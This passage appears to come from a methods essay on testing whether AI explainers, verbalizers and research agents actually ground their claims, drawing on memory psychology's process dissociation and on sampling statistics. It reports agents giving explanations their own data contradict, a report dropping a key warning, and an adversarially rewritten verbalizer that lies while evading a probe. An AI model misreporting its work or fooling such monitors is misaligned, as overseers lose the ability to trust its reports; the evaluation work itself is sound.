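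The checker certified 85 results, of which 78 were traceable. However, 80 of the 126 results it didn't certify were also traceable, so failure to verify a claim is poor evidence that it is false. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human annotators, recognised nearly all the traceable results but also accepted 19 of the 47 results that came from the wrong place. Both methods accepted 52 results, and they were right about 51 of them.

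*RIDAR* (2026), a system for monitoring research agents, has useful categories for marking claims: those the records contradict, those about work with no record, and those the records neither support nor contradict. The checklist in *ResearchGym* (2026) adds a check for results that appear in the transcript before any evaluation has run. This check bears directly on prior knowledge, because a number the agent wrote down before the experiment can't have come from it.

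### A correct result with a false explanation

An explanation can be wrong even when the number it explains is correct and comes from the right experiment. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave coding agents a simulation of a light detector in ice and asked whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons. Three of the five agents that received no hints measured the share of light arriving in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At 10 metres this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents attributed the difference to electrons producing a sharper initial burst.

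Their own data contradict this. Eulig found that the share of light arriving within one nanosecond of the first photon was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. Electron events contain much more light, so a few late arrivals stretch their total duration, and most of the light then falls in the first quarter of that duration. None of the three agents had calculated the quantity their explanation was about.

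Five other agents received a similar false claim as background, that electrons have the larger share of early light. They had to calculate the share of light within a fixed time window and the overall spread of arrival times. All five rejected the claim based on the evidence, so the agents could evidently read such data once the task had them make the relevant calculation. However, one of the five then chose the spread as its main measure and defended that choice with other claims that its own tables contradict.

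An evaluator can repeat the recalculation or test the explanation under new conditions. At 25 metres, for instance, the three agents' measure was 0.51 for both particles. Of the study's 28 runs, 7 had a result that looked right but a false or overextended explanation, and the two checks together caught all 7.

Checking a report claim by claim doesn't reveal what the report leaves out. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tests auditing agents by taking 50 claims from research reports, inflating the results in 25, and asking the auditors to find the false ones, which is a good way to measure how reliable a checker is. But in one example, all three auditors missed that a report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. To catch omissions, the evaluator has to start from the logs, list the important results and warnings, and check whether each one appears in the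 report.

### Claims about activations

Researchers can't look up a verbalizer's claims in an activation as they could in a log, but they can compare them with the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to study false claims in the explanations from their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each explanation, judge whether the text supported them, and rate how specific they were. Haiku sometimes misclassified a claim but was generally reliable.

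Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation might correctly identify the Joseon dynasty as the subject but name a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that isn't in the passage. Most false claims were at least somewhat related to the text.

The claims most likely to be true are therefore often the least informative. "Korean history" is probably true of every activation in that passage and in thousands of other passages, so it reveals little about what the model was doing at a particular word.

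Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across positions were more likely to be true. In another test, they deleted claims one at a time and had the reconstructor rebuild the activation from what remained. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The results for individual texts were too noisy to judge a single claim.

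The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the autoencoder trained, so longer training is unlikely to solve the problem. All these measurements concern claims about the input text. Auditors most want to know what a model believes or plans, and nobody has shown that themes or repeated claims are equally reliable when a verbalizer describes those.

For a fact chosen in advance, the evaluator can compare the verbalizer's claim with the output of a separately trained probe. Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M. The probe's scores separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.82 on the ordinary model and 0.96 on a model trained to keep the chosen facts readable. When an adversary rewrote the explanations to lie while keeping the reconstruction score high, the AUC fell to 0.51 (about chance) on the ordinary model, but only to 0.95 on the specially trained one. So on an ordinary model,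 a probe may catch unintentional errors but miss deliberate deception.

### Recovering the text before answering

A question can prompt a false claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that invented answers from activation oracles were harder to recognise than invented statements from the autoencoder, because an oracle can base a plausible answer on the question.

The two-stage method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* avoids this by giving the question only to the second model. The first model, the inverter, rebuilds a text from the activation of the text's last token, and the second answers the question from the rebuilt text.

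One test used 250 single-sentence summaries of patients' notes. The table compares the two-stage method with three verbalizers that answer in one step, and with the answering model given no text.

| Score | One-step verbalizers | Two-stage method | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 0.01–0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Invented name | 0.87–0.99 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Age within two years | 0.32–0.39 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
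| Correct sex | 0.99–1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Main complaint | 0.46–0.52 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Key medical finding | 0.01–0.04 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The one-step verbalizers nearly always gave a name, and it was nearly always wrong. The two-stage method rarely gave the right name either, but it usually left the name out, which is much better for a reader who can't check the answer.

A fact missing from the recovered text may still be in the activation, as the result for the patient's sex shows. The two-stage method did no better than the answering model did without any text, yet the one-step verbalizers were almost always right, so the activations must have held the information. An earlier version of the inverter had also scored 0.96. Further training, which rewarded it for preserving the gist, details, names and numbers, made it worse at recovering the patient's sex.

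The inverter is also a language model and can make things up, as it did with one name in ten. Exposing the text makes these errors easier to find, but someone still has to compare the text with the original.

### When agreement is evidence

Another way to filter out false claims is to ask the same question several times and keep the answer only if most of the responses agree. Bauer and colleagues did this with an oracle that had to name a Taboo model's secret word. Without filtering, its accuracy was 46.6%. They sampled ten answers for each item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, and on those the oracle was right 94.3% of the time.

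Out of 1,000 items, the filter would keep 194, of which about 183 would be right and 11 wrong. It would discard the other 806, including many that the oracle could have answered correctly. That tradeoff suits an auditor who needs a few reliable leads, and the filter requires no training.

The filter works here because the secret word varies between models, so a habitual guess would pass the filter but score badly. On other questions, all ten answers may come from the same prior knowledge and still look right. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors that a language model repeats across samples. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but at least as many repeated ones. All four types of detection method tested had trouble with the repeated errors.

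Suppose a target model has learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, as in the shuffled version of PersonaQA. A verbalizer recovers only his name from the activations and guesses "Pakistan" 90% of the time. The probability that at least eight of ten independent answers are "Pakistan" is

45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.93

so the false answer will pass the filter 93% of the time, even though the verbalizer has read nothing about his country. If it had instead been guessing evenly among five countries, eight matching answers would occur only about once in 2,600 attempts. The same agreement is strong evidence in one case and worthless in the other.

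To tell these cases apart, the evaluator can also ask the verbalizer ten times with the name in the prompt but no activations:

| Ten answers from the name alone | Ten answers with activations | What the agreement indicates |
|---|---|---|
| 9 Pakistan, 1 India | 9 Pakistan, 1 India | Nothing, since the name explains it |
| 9 Pakistan, 1 India | 9 France, 1 Pakistan | The activations changed the answer |
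| Spread over six countries | 9 France, 1 Italy | The activations narrowed the answer |

In the first row, the target might have learned "Pakistan", and the verbalizer might have read it. Repeating the question can't show whether this happened. Even in the other two rows, the activations may have supplied the answer only through nearby words in the input, so a full check would give the blind run all the text the target had read.

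Asking a different model helps when the two models make different mistakes, and *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that repeated errors often differ between models. But Claude and GPT-5 had both learned about the circuit for Mary and John, so their agreement on what one of its heads does could come from the same published paper. A claim repeated across neighbouring tokens has a similar weakness, because the activations are computed from mostly the same preceding text and the same verbalizer describes them all. If the verbalizer associates a certain king with the Joseon dynasty, it may name him at all ten positions.

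## Estimating how much each source contributed

When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between two descriptions of a program, it was right 98.98% of the time with the original names and 76.11% of the time with names taken from another program. Neither figure is the share of answers that came from the code. A model that looked only at the names would also have done well with the original ones, and some of the right answers with the misleading names may have been lucky guesses. Memory researchers had much the same problem in the 1980s and found a way to combine two such figures to estimate how much each source contributed.

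### Recollection and familiarity

People may recognise a word because they remember reading it, or only because it seems familiar. *Attention, memory and consciousness* (Balota, 2026) describes an experiment in which remembering and familiarity had opposite effects. People read aloud a list of names such as Sebastian Weisdorf, learned that none of them was famous, and later had to pick out famous names. Those who had been distracted while reading were more likely to call a name from the list famous than a new one, because it seemed familiar and they couldn't remember why. Those who had paid full attention were less likely to call a name from the list famous than a new one.

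In 1991 Larry Jacoby, one of the psychologists behind that experiment, published the process dissociation procedure. It compares a test in which both kinds of memory lead to the same answer with one in which they lead to different answers. In one of Jacoby's experiments, people first read some words or solved them as anagrams, and then heard other words. They had to say "old" to words from either part on the inclusion test, but only to words they had heard on the exclusion test. On the exclusion test, someone who recollects that a word came from the first part will correctly answer "new", so people who wrongly say "old" find the word familiar without recollecting where it came from.

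Let R be the probability of recollecting a word and A the probability that familiarity, the automatic kind of memory, leads to "old". If the two are independent, meaning that recollecting a word makes it neither more nor less likely to seem familiar, then the rates of "old" answers are, as Hirshman (1998) sets out in *On the logic of testing the independence assumption in the process-dissociation procedure*,

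inclusion = R + A − R × A

exclusion = A × (1 − R)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives R = inclusion − exclusion, and then A = exclusion ÷ (1 − R). If people say "old" to 80% of previously read words on the inclusion test and 30% on the exclusion test, R is 0.5 and A is 0.6.

Jacoby found that distraction lowered the estimate of recollection but hardly changed the estimate of familiarity. According to Balota, a later review of 20 studies found that similar manipulations changed the recollection estimate by 0.24 on average and the familiarity estimate by 0.002, as expected if the two estimates measure different things.

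### Code and names as the two sources

Psychologists have since used the procedure for tasks that resemble reading a program with a misleading name. In the weapon identification task, which Laukenmann (2023) reviews in *The Influence of Race on Weapon Identification*, people see a face, then briefly see a gun or a tool, and must identify the object. The face corresponds to the program's name and the object to its code. People mistake tools for guns more often after seeing a Black man's face than after a white man's. Payne (2005), in *Conceptualizing Control in Social Cognition*, used process dissociation to separate people's control over their answers from the automatic influence of the stereotype. The automatic bias was more likely to affect the behaviour of people with poor executive control.

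For programs, let R be the chance that the explainer relies on the code and N the chance that it follows the name when it doesn't. Then

right when name and code agree = R + (1 − R) × N

follows the name when they conflict = (1 − R) × N

GPT-4o-mini was right for 0.9898 of the programs with their original names, and it followed the misleading names for 1 − 0.7611 = 0.2389. So

R = 0.9898 − 0.2389 = 0.75

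N = 0.2389 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 0.96

By this estimate, the model relied on the code for three-quarters of the programs and nearly always followed the name for the rest. (There were only two descriptions to choose from, so an N of 0.5 would mean that the names had no influence.)

This calculation is only an illustration. Shen and colleagues didn't use process dissociation, and some of their misleading names may have suited the program by accident.

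Their programs with anonymous names provide a check on the result. A placeholder such as func0 gives the model nothing to follow, so if it doesn't rely on the code it has to guess, and half of its guesses will be right. GPT-4o-mini also scored 0.9898 on these programs:

R + (1 − R) × 0.5 = 0.9898, so R = 0.98

The other three models show the same gap:

| Model | R from agreeing and conflicting names | N | R from anonymous names |
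|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The right-hand column comes closer to measuring whether the model can read the code, and the left-hand column to measuring whether it relies on the code when the names disagree. The procedure assumes that R is the same in every condition, which is not true here. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. If the task used about 600 programs, as the matching task did, chance would typically move GPT-4o-mini's 0.75 by no more than four points.

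The assumption has failed with people too. *The invariance assumption in process-dissociation models* (Klauer, Dittrich and colleagues, 2015) tested it in three domains and found violations. Laukenmann reports that the faces normally had their main effect on which answer people leaned towards. When people deliberately used race as a cue, the faces also affected how well they could tell guns from tools.

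### When the name overrides the code

In the equations above, the name matters only when the explainer doesn't rely on the code. It's also possible that the name sometimes settles the answer even though the explainer could have read the code. Let W be the chance of that, and q the explainer's success rate with neutral names. Then

right when name and code conflict = (1 − W) × q

right when they agree = W + (1 − W) × q

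For GPT-4o-mini, q is 0.9898, so W = 1 − 0.7611 ÷ 0.9898 = 0.23. The second equation predicts that the model will be right 99.2% of the time with the original names, and the actual figure was 99.0%. This version uses the same reading ability for all three conditions, so there is no longer a gap to explain. Its predictions for Llama 3 and DeepSeek are also within half a percentage point of the actual figures.

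The close fit is weak evidence because these three models scored about 99% with neutral names, so any value of W would predict a score between 99% and 100%. GPT-3.5-turbo is a better test because it scored 81% with neutral names. Its predicted score was 88%, but its actual score was 93%. Good names probably also helped that model with programs it couldn't otherwise work out. An equation that included both effects would have three unknowns, so it would fit three scores closely even if it were wrong.

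Laukenmann compared several such accounts of weapon identification, using response times as well as errors. In the preferred account, an automatic response comes first, and the person may or may not overcome it. Response times are harder to interpret for a language model, but an evaluator can add conditions much more easily than a psychologist can, such as programs with vague or only slightly misleading names.

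An evaluator should report the scores obtained with agreeing, neutral and conflicting names alongside any estimate of R, because readers can interpret those scores without accepting either set of equations.

### The dispute over independence

The best-known criticism of process dissociation is of its assumption that recollection and familiarity are independent. Curran and Hintzman (1995) argued in *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation* that this assumption is false. According to Balota's summary, they found that the estimates of recollection and familiarity were correlated. In a further study, giving people longer to study the words raised the recollection estimate but, oddly, lowered the familiarity estimate. Their explanation was that the procedure underestimates familiarity when the same items are both easy to recollect and familiar.

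The same could happen with programs. Imagine that half of them have clear code and informative names, with R and N both 0.9, and the other half have obscure code and vague names, with both at 0.5. When names and code agree, the explainer is right for 99% of the first half and 75% of the second, or 87% overall. When they conflict, it follows the name for 9% and 25%, or 17% overall. The procedure then gives

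R = 0.87 − 0.17 = 0.70

N = 0.17 ÷ 0.30 = 0.57

The true average of both N and R is 0.70, so the estimate of N is too low but the estimate of R is correct. Averaging across programs doesn't distort R, because R is a simple difference that holds for each program, but it does distort N, which is a ratio. *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models* (Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch, 2024) works out more generally when models of this family make sense for pooled data. For an evaluator who mainly wants R, this criticism matters less than the possibility that R changes between conditions.

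Jacoby, Begg and Toth (1997) replied in *In defense of functional independence* that even extremely high correlations between items are likely to have trivial effects. They thought the odd results came from using the procedure under the wrong conditions. According to Balota, Jacoby suspected that the participants had written down the first word that came to mind and then checked whether they recognised it. Jacoby got the odd results again with the original instructions, but his results were consistent with independence when the instructions discouraged this strategy.

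Jacoby and colleagues had also treated a steady estimate of A as support for independence. Hirshman objected that A can stay steady for other reasons. When people remember the source of a word better, they tend to do better on both tests, so the exclusion rate falls as R rises. A is the exclusion rate divided by 1 − R, so its numerator and denominator shrink together. Hirshman recommends comparing the fit of a model that assumes independence with that of one that doesn't. Two test conditions are too few for this, because the model that doesn't assume independence has more unknowns than there are data points.

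Another problem is response bias, a general preference for one answer. *Response Bias and the Process-Dissociation Procedure* (Yonelinas and Jacoby, 1996) compares two statistical ways of handling it in memory tests. With an AI explainer, the evaluator can remove much of the problem in advance by presenting each pair of descriptions in both orders, in case the explainer prefers whichever comes first.

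### Counting programs instead of responses

Every rate in these equations comes from a limited sample. Gemma misstated the range of `randomNum` in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 after the parameters became a and b. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n the number of responses, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 26 of 30 it runs from about 70% to 95%, and for 1 of 30 from about 1% to 17%. These intervals are far apart, so renaming the parameters clearly made a difference in this script.

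Thirty responses are also enough for the rule Karvonen and colleagues used, which labelled a claim as true only if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points. If an edit had no effect and the behaviour occurred half the time, a change that large would appear by chance in about 1 in 7,000 experiments. To save money, they sampled only 10 responses for their training data, and under the same assumptions a change that large would appear by chance in about 1 in 25 experiments.

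None of this says how often names mislead Gemma in other scripts. Thirty responses to one script are thirty observations of a single case. Suppose names mislead an explainer 90% of the time on half of all programs and 10% of the time on the other half. The average is 50%, but anyone who tests one program will get something near 90% or 10%, and taking more responses won't help. With m programs and k responses to each, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true average) is

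√(0.16 ÷ m + 0.09 ÷ (m × k))

where 0.16 is the variance between programs and 0.09 the variance between responses to the same program. Ten programs with 30 responses each give a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and 300 programs with one response each give about 3. The 300 responses from ten programs are worth only about 15 responses from different programs.

Programs from the same project can also resemble each other, so Shen and colleagues grouped the variables in their control task by project when calculating intervals. GPT-4o-mini scored 5.4 points higher with misleading names than with placeholders, with an interval from 1.2 to 9.8.

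An evaluator can get more from the same number of programs by using each one in both conditions. McNemar's test, which Shen and colleagues used, ignores the questions whose result stayed the same and asks whether the rest changed more often in one direction than chance would explain. If c answers changed and the larger group has b of them, then

p = 2 × Σ (from i = b to c) C(c, i) × 0.5ᶜ

where p is now the probability of a split at least this uneven if changes in both directions were equally likely. For an explainer whose score rises from 70 to 78 out of 100 with the code, p is 0.008 if 8 answers improved and none got worse, but 0.22 if 20 improved and 12 got worse. With fewer than six changed answers, p can't fall below 0.05 even if they all changed in the same direction.

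Evaluators usually make several comparisons, and one in twenty will give p below 0.05 by chance. Holm's correction, which Shen and colleagues applied within each model, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less, and so on.

An evaluator who reports zero uplift should also give the interval, so readers can see how large an uplift the test might have missed.

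### From results to a verdict

The table lists the tests roughly from least to most effort. Withholding the artifact requires one extra run per question, while planting facts requires training a model. Checking single claims comes last because someone has to repeat it for every new explanation.

| Test | Result | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the artifact | Blind score near the maximum | Nothing about reading, because the questions are too easy to guess |
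| | No uplift, though there was room for one | No evidence that the artifact helped on these questions |
| | Clear uplift | Something in the artifact helped, possibly only its names |
| Probe for recall | The explainer recites details nobody could infer | Its success here may be memory, so the other tests need new or disguised artifacts |
| | It recites nothing | Recall is less likely, but it may still be guessing |
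| Swap in another artifact, or its results | The explanation stays the same | The explanation didn't depend on the part that changed |
| | The explanation fits the new artifact | It depends on the artifact, at least when the difference is large |
| Edit the program | Right with neutral names, but follows conflicting ones | The explainer can read the code but doesn't always rely on it |
| | Wrong with neutral names too | It misreads the code or relies on memory of standard patterns |
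| | Right in every version | Its claims about the edited behaviour are grounded |
| Plant different facts in two copies of a model | It names each copy's own fact | It reads something that the copy learned |
| | It gives the same answer for both | The answer doesn't come from what the copies learned |
| Check single claims | True, and rare in blind runs | Good evidence that this claim came from the artifact |
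| | True, but common in blind runs | The claim is usable, but its source is unknown |

Suppose a bank wants to use an AI explainer to look for tampering in a supplier's code. Its auditor picks 200 functions from different parts of the code and writes one question about each, asking which of two outputs the function returns for a given input. One is the original function's output, and the other is the output of a slightly edited version.

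The auditor first gives the explainer only each function's name and a one-line description, and the explainer answers 150 of 200 questions correctly. When it can see the code, it answers 186 correctly. 44 answers change from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, a difference that chance would almost never produce. So the code helps, but the 75% score without it means that many of the answers are easy to guess.

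The supplier never published the code, and the explainer can't continue any of 20 functions word for word when the auditor shows it the first half of each, so recall is unlikely. The auditor then puts a different function's code under 20 of the names, and 18 of the explanations describe the new code. This is encouraging, but a completely different function is much easier to notice than a changed operator.

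The auditor then makes the small edits, runs both versions to confirm that their outputs differ, and asks the questions again. The auditor doesn't need to plant facts, because the artifact is a program.

| Version of the function | Right answers out of 200 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Code withheld | 150 (75%) | 69–80% |
| Original | 186 (93%) | 89–96% |
| Edited, neutral names | 182 (91%) | 86–94% |
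| Edited, original names | 142 (71%) | 64–77% |
| Edited, original names, with a warning that names may be wrong | 168 (84%) | 78–88% |

With the original names, the explainer gave the unedited function's output for 58 of the edited functions, or 29%. Process dissociation gives R = 0.93 − 0.29 = 0.64, while the neutral names give 0.82. The original names therefore made the explainer miss edits it could often have found. The warning helped, but less than removing the names did.

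The bank can reasonably use this explainer to document ordinary code, but it shouldn't treat a reassuring explanation as a sign that nobody has tampered with a function. If the supplier's code has 10,000 functions and someone has altered 10 of them in this way, the explainer will describe about three of the 10 as if they were untouched. Its overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.02 percentage points, so the bank wouldn't notice the tampering from accuracy figures. Real attackers may hide their changes better than the auditor did.

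An easy improvement is to ask about every function twice, once with its original names and once with neutral ones, and have a person run any function for which the answers differ. Among the 200 edited functions, the explainer was right only with neutral names for 46 and only with the original names for 6, so this check would flag 52. It was right both times for 136 and gave the old output both times for the remaining 12 (6%).
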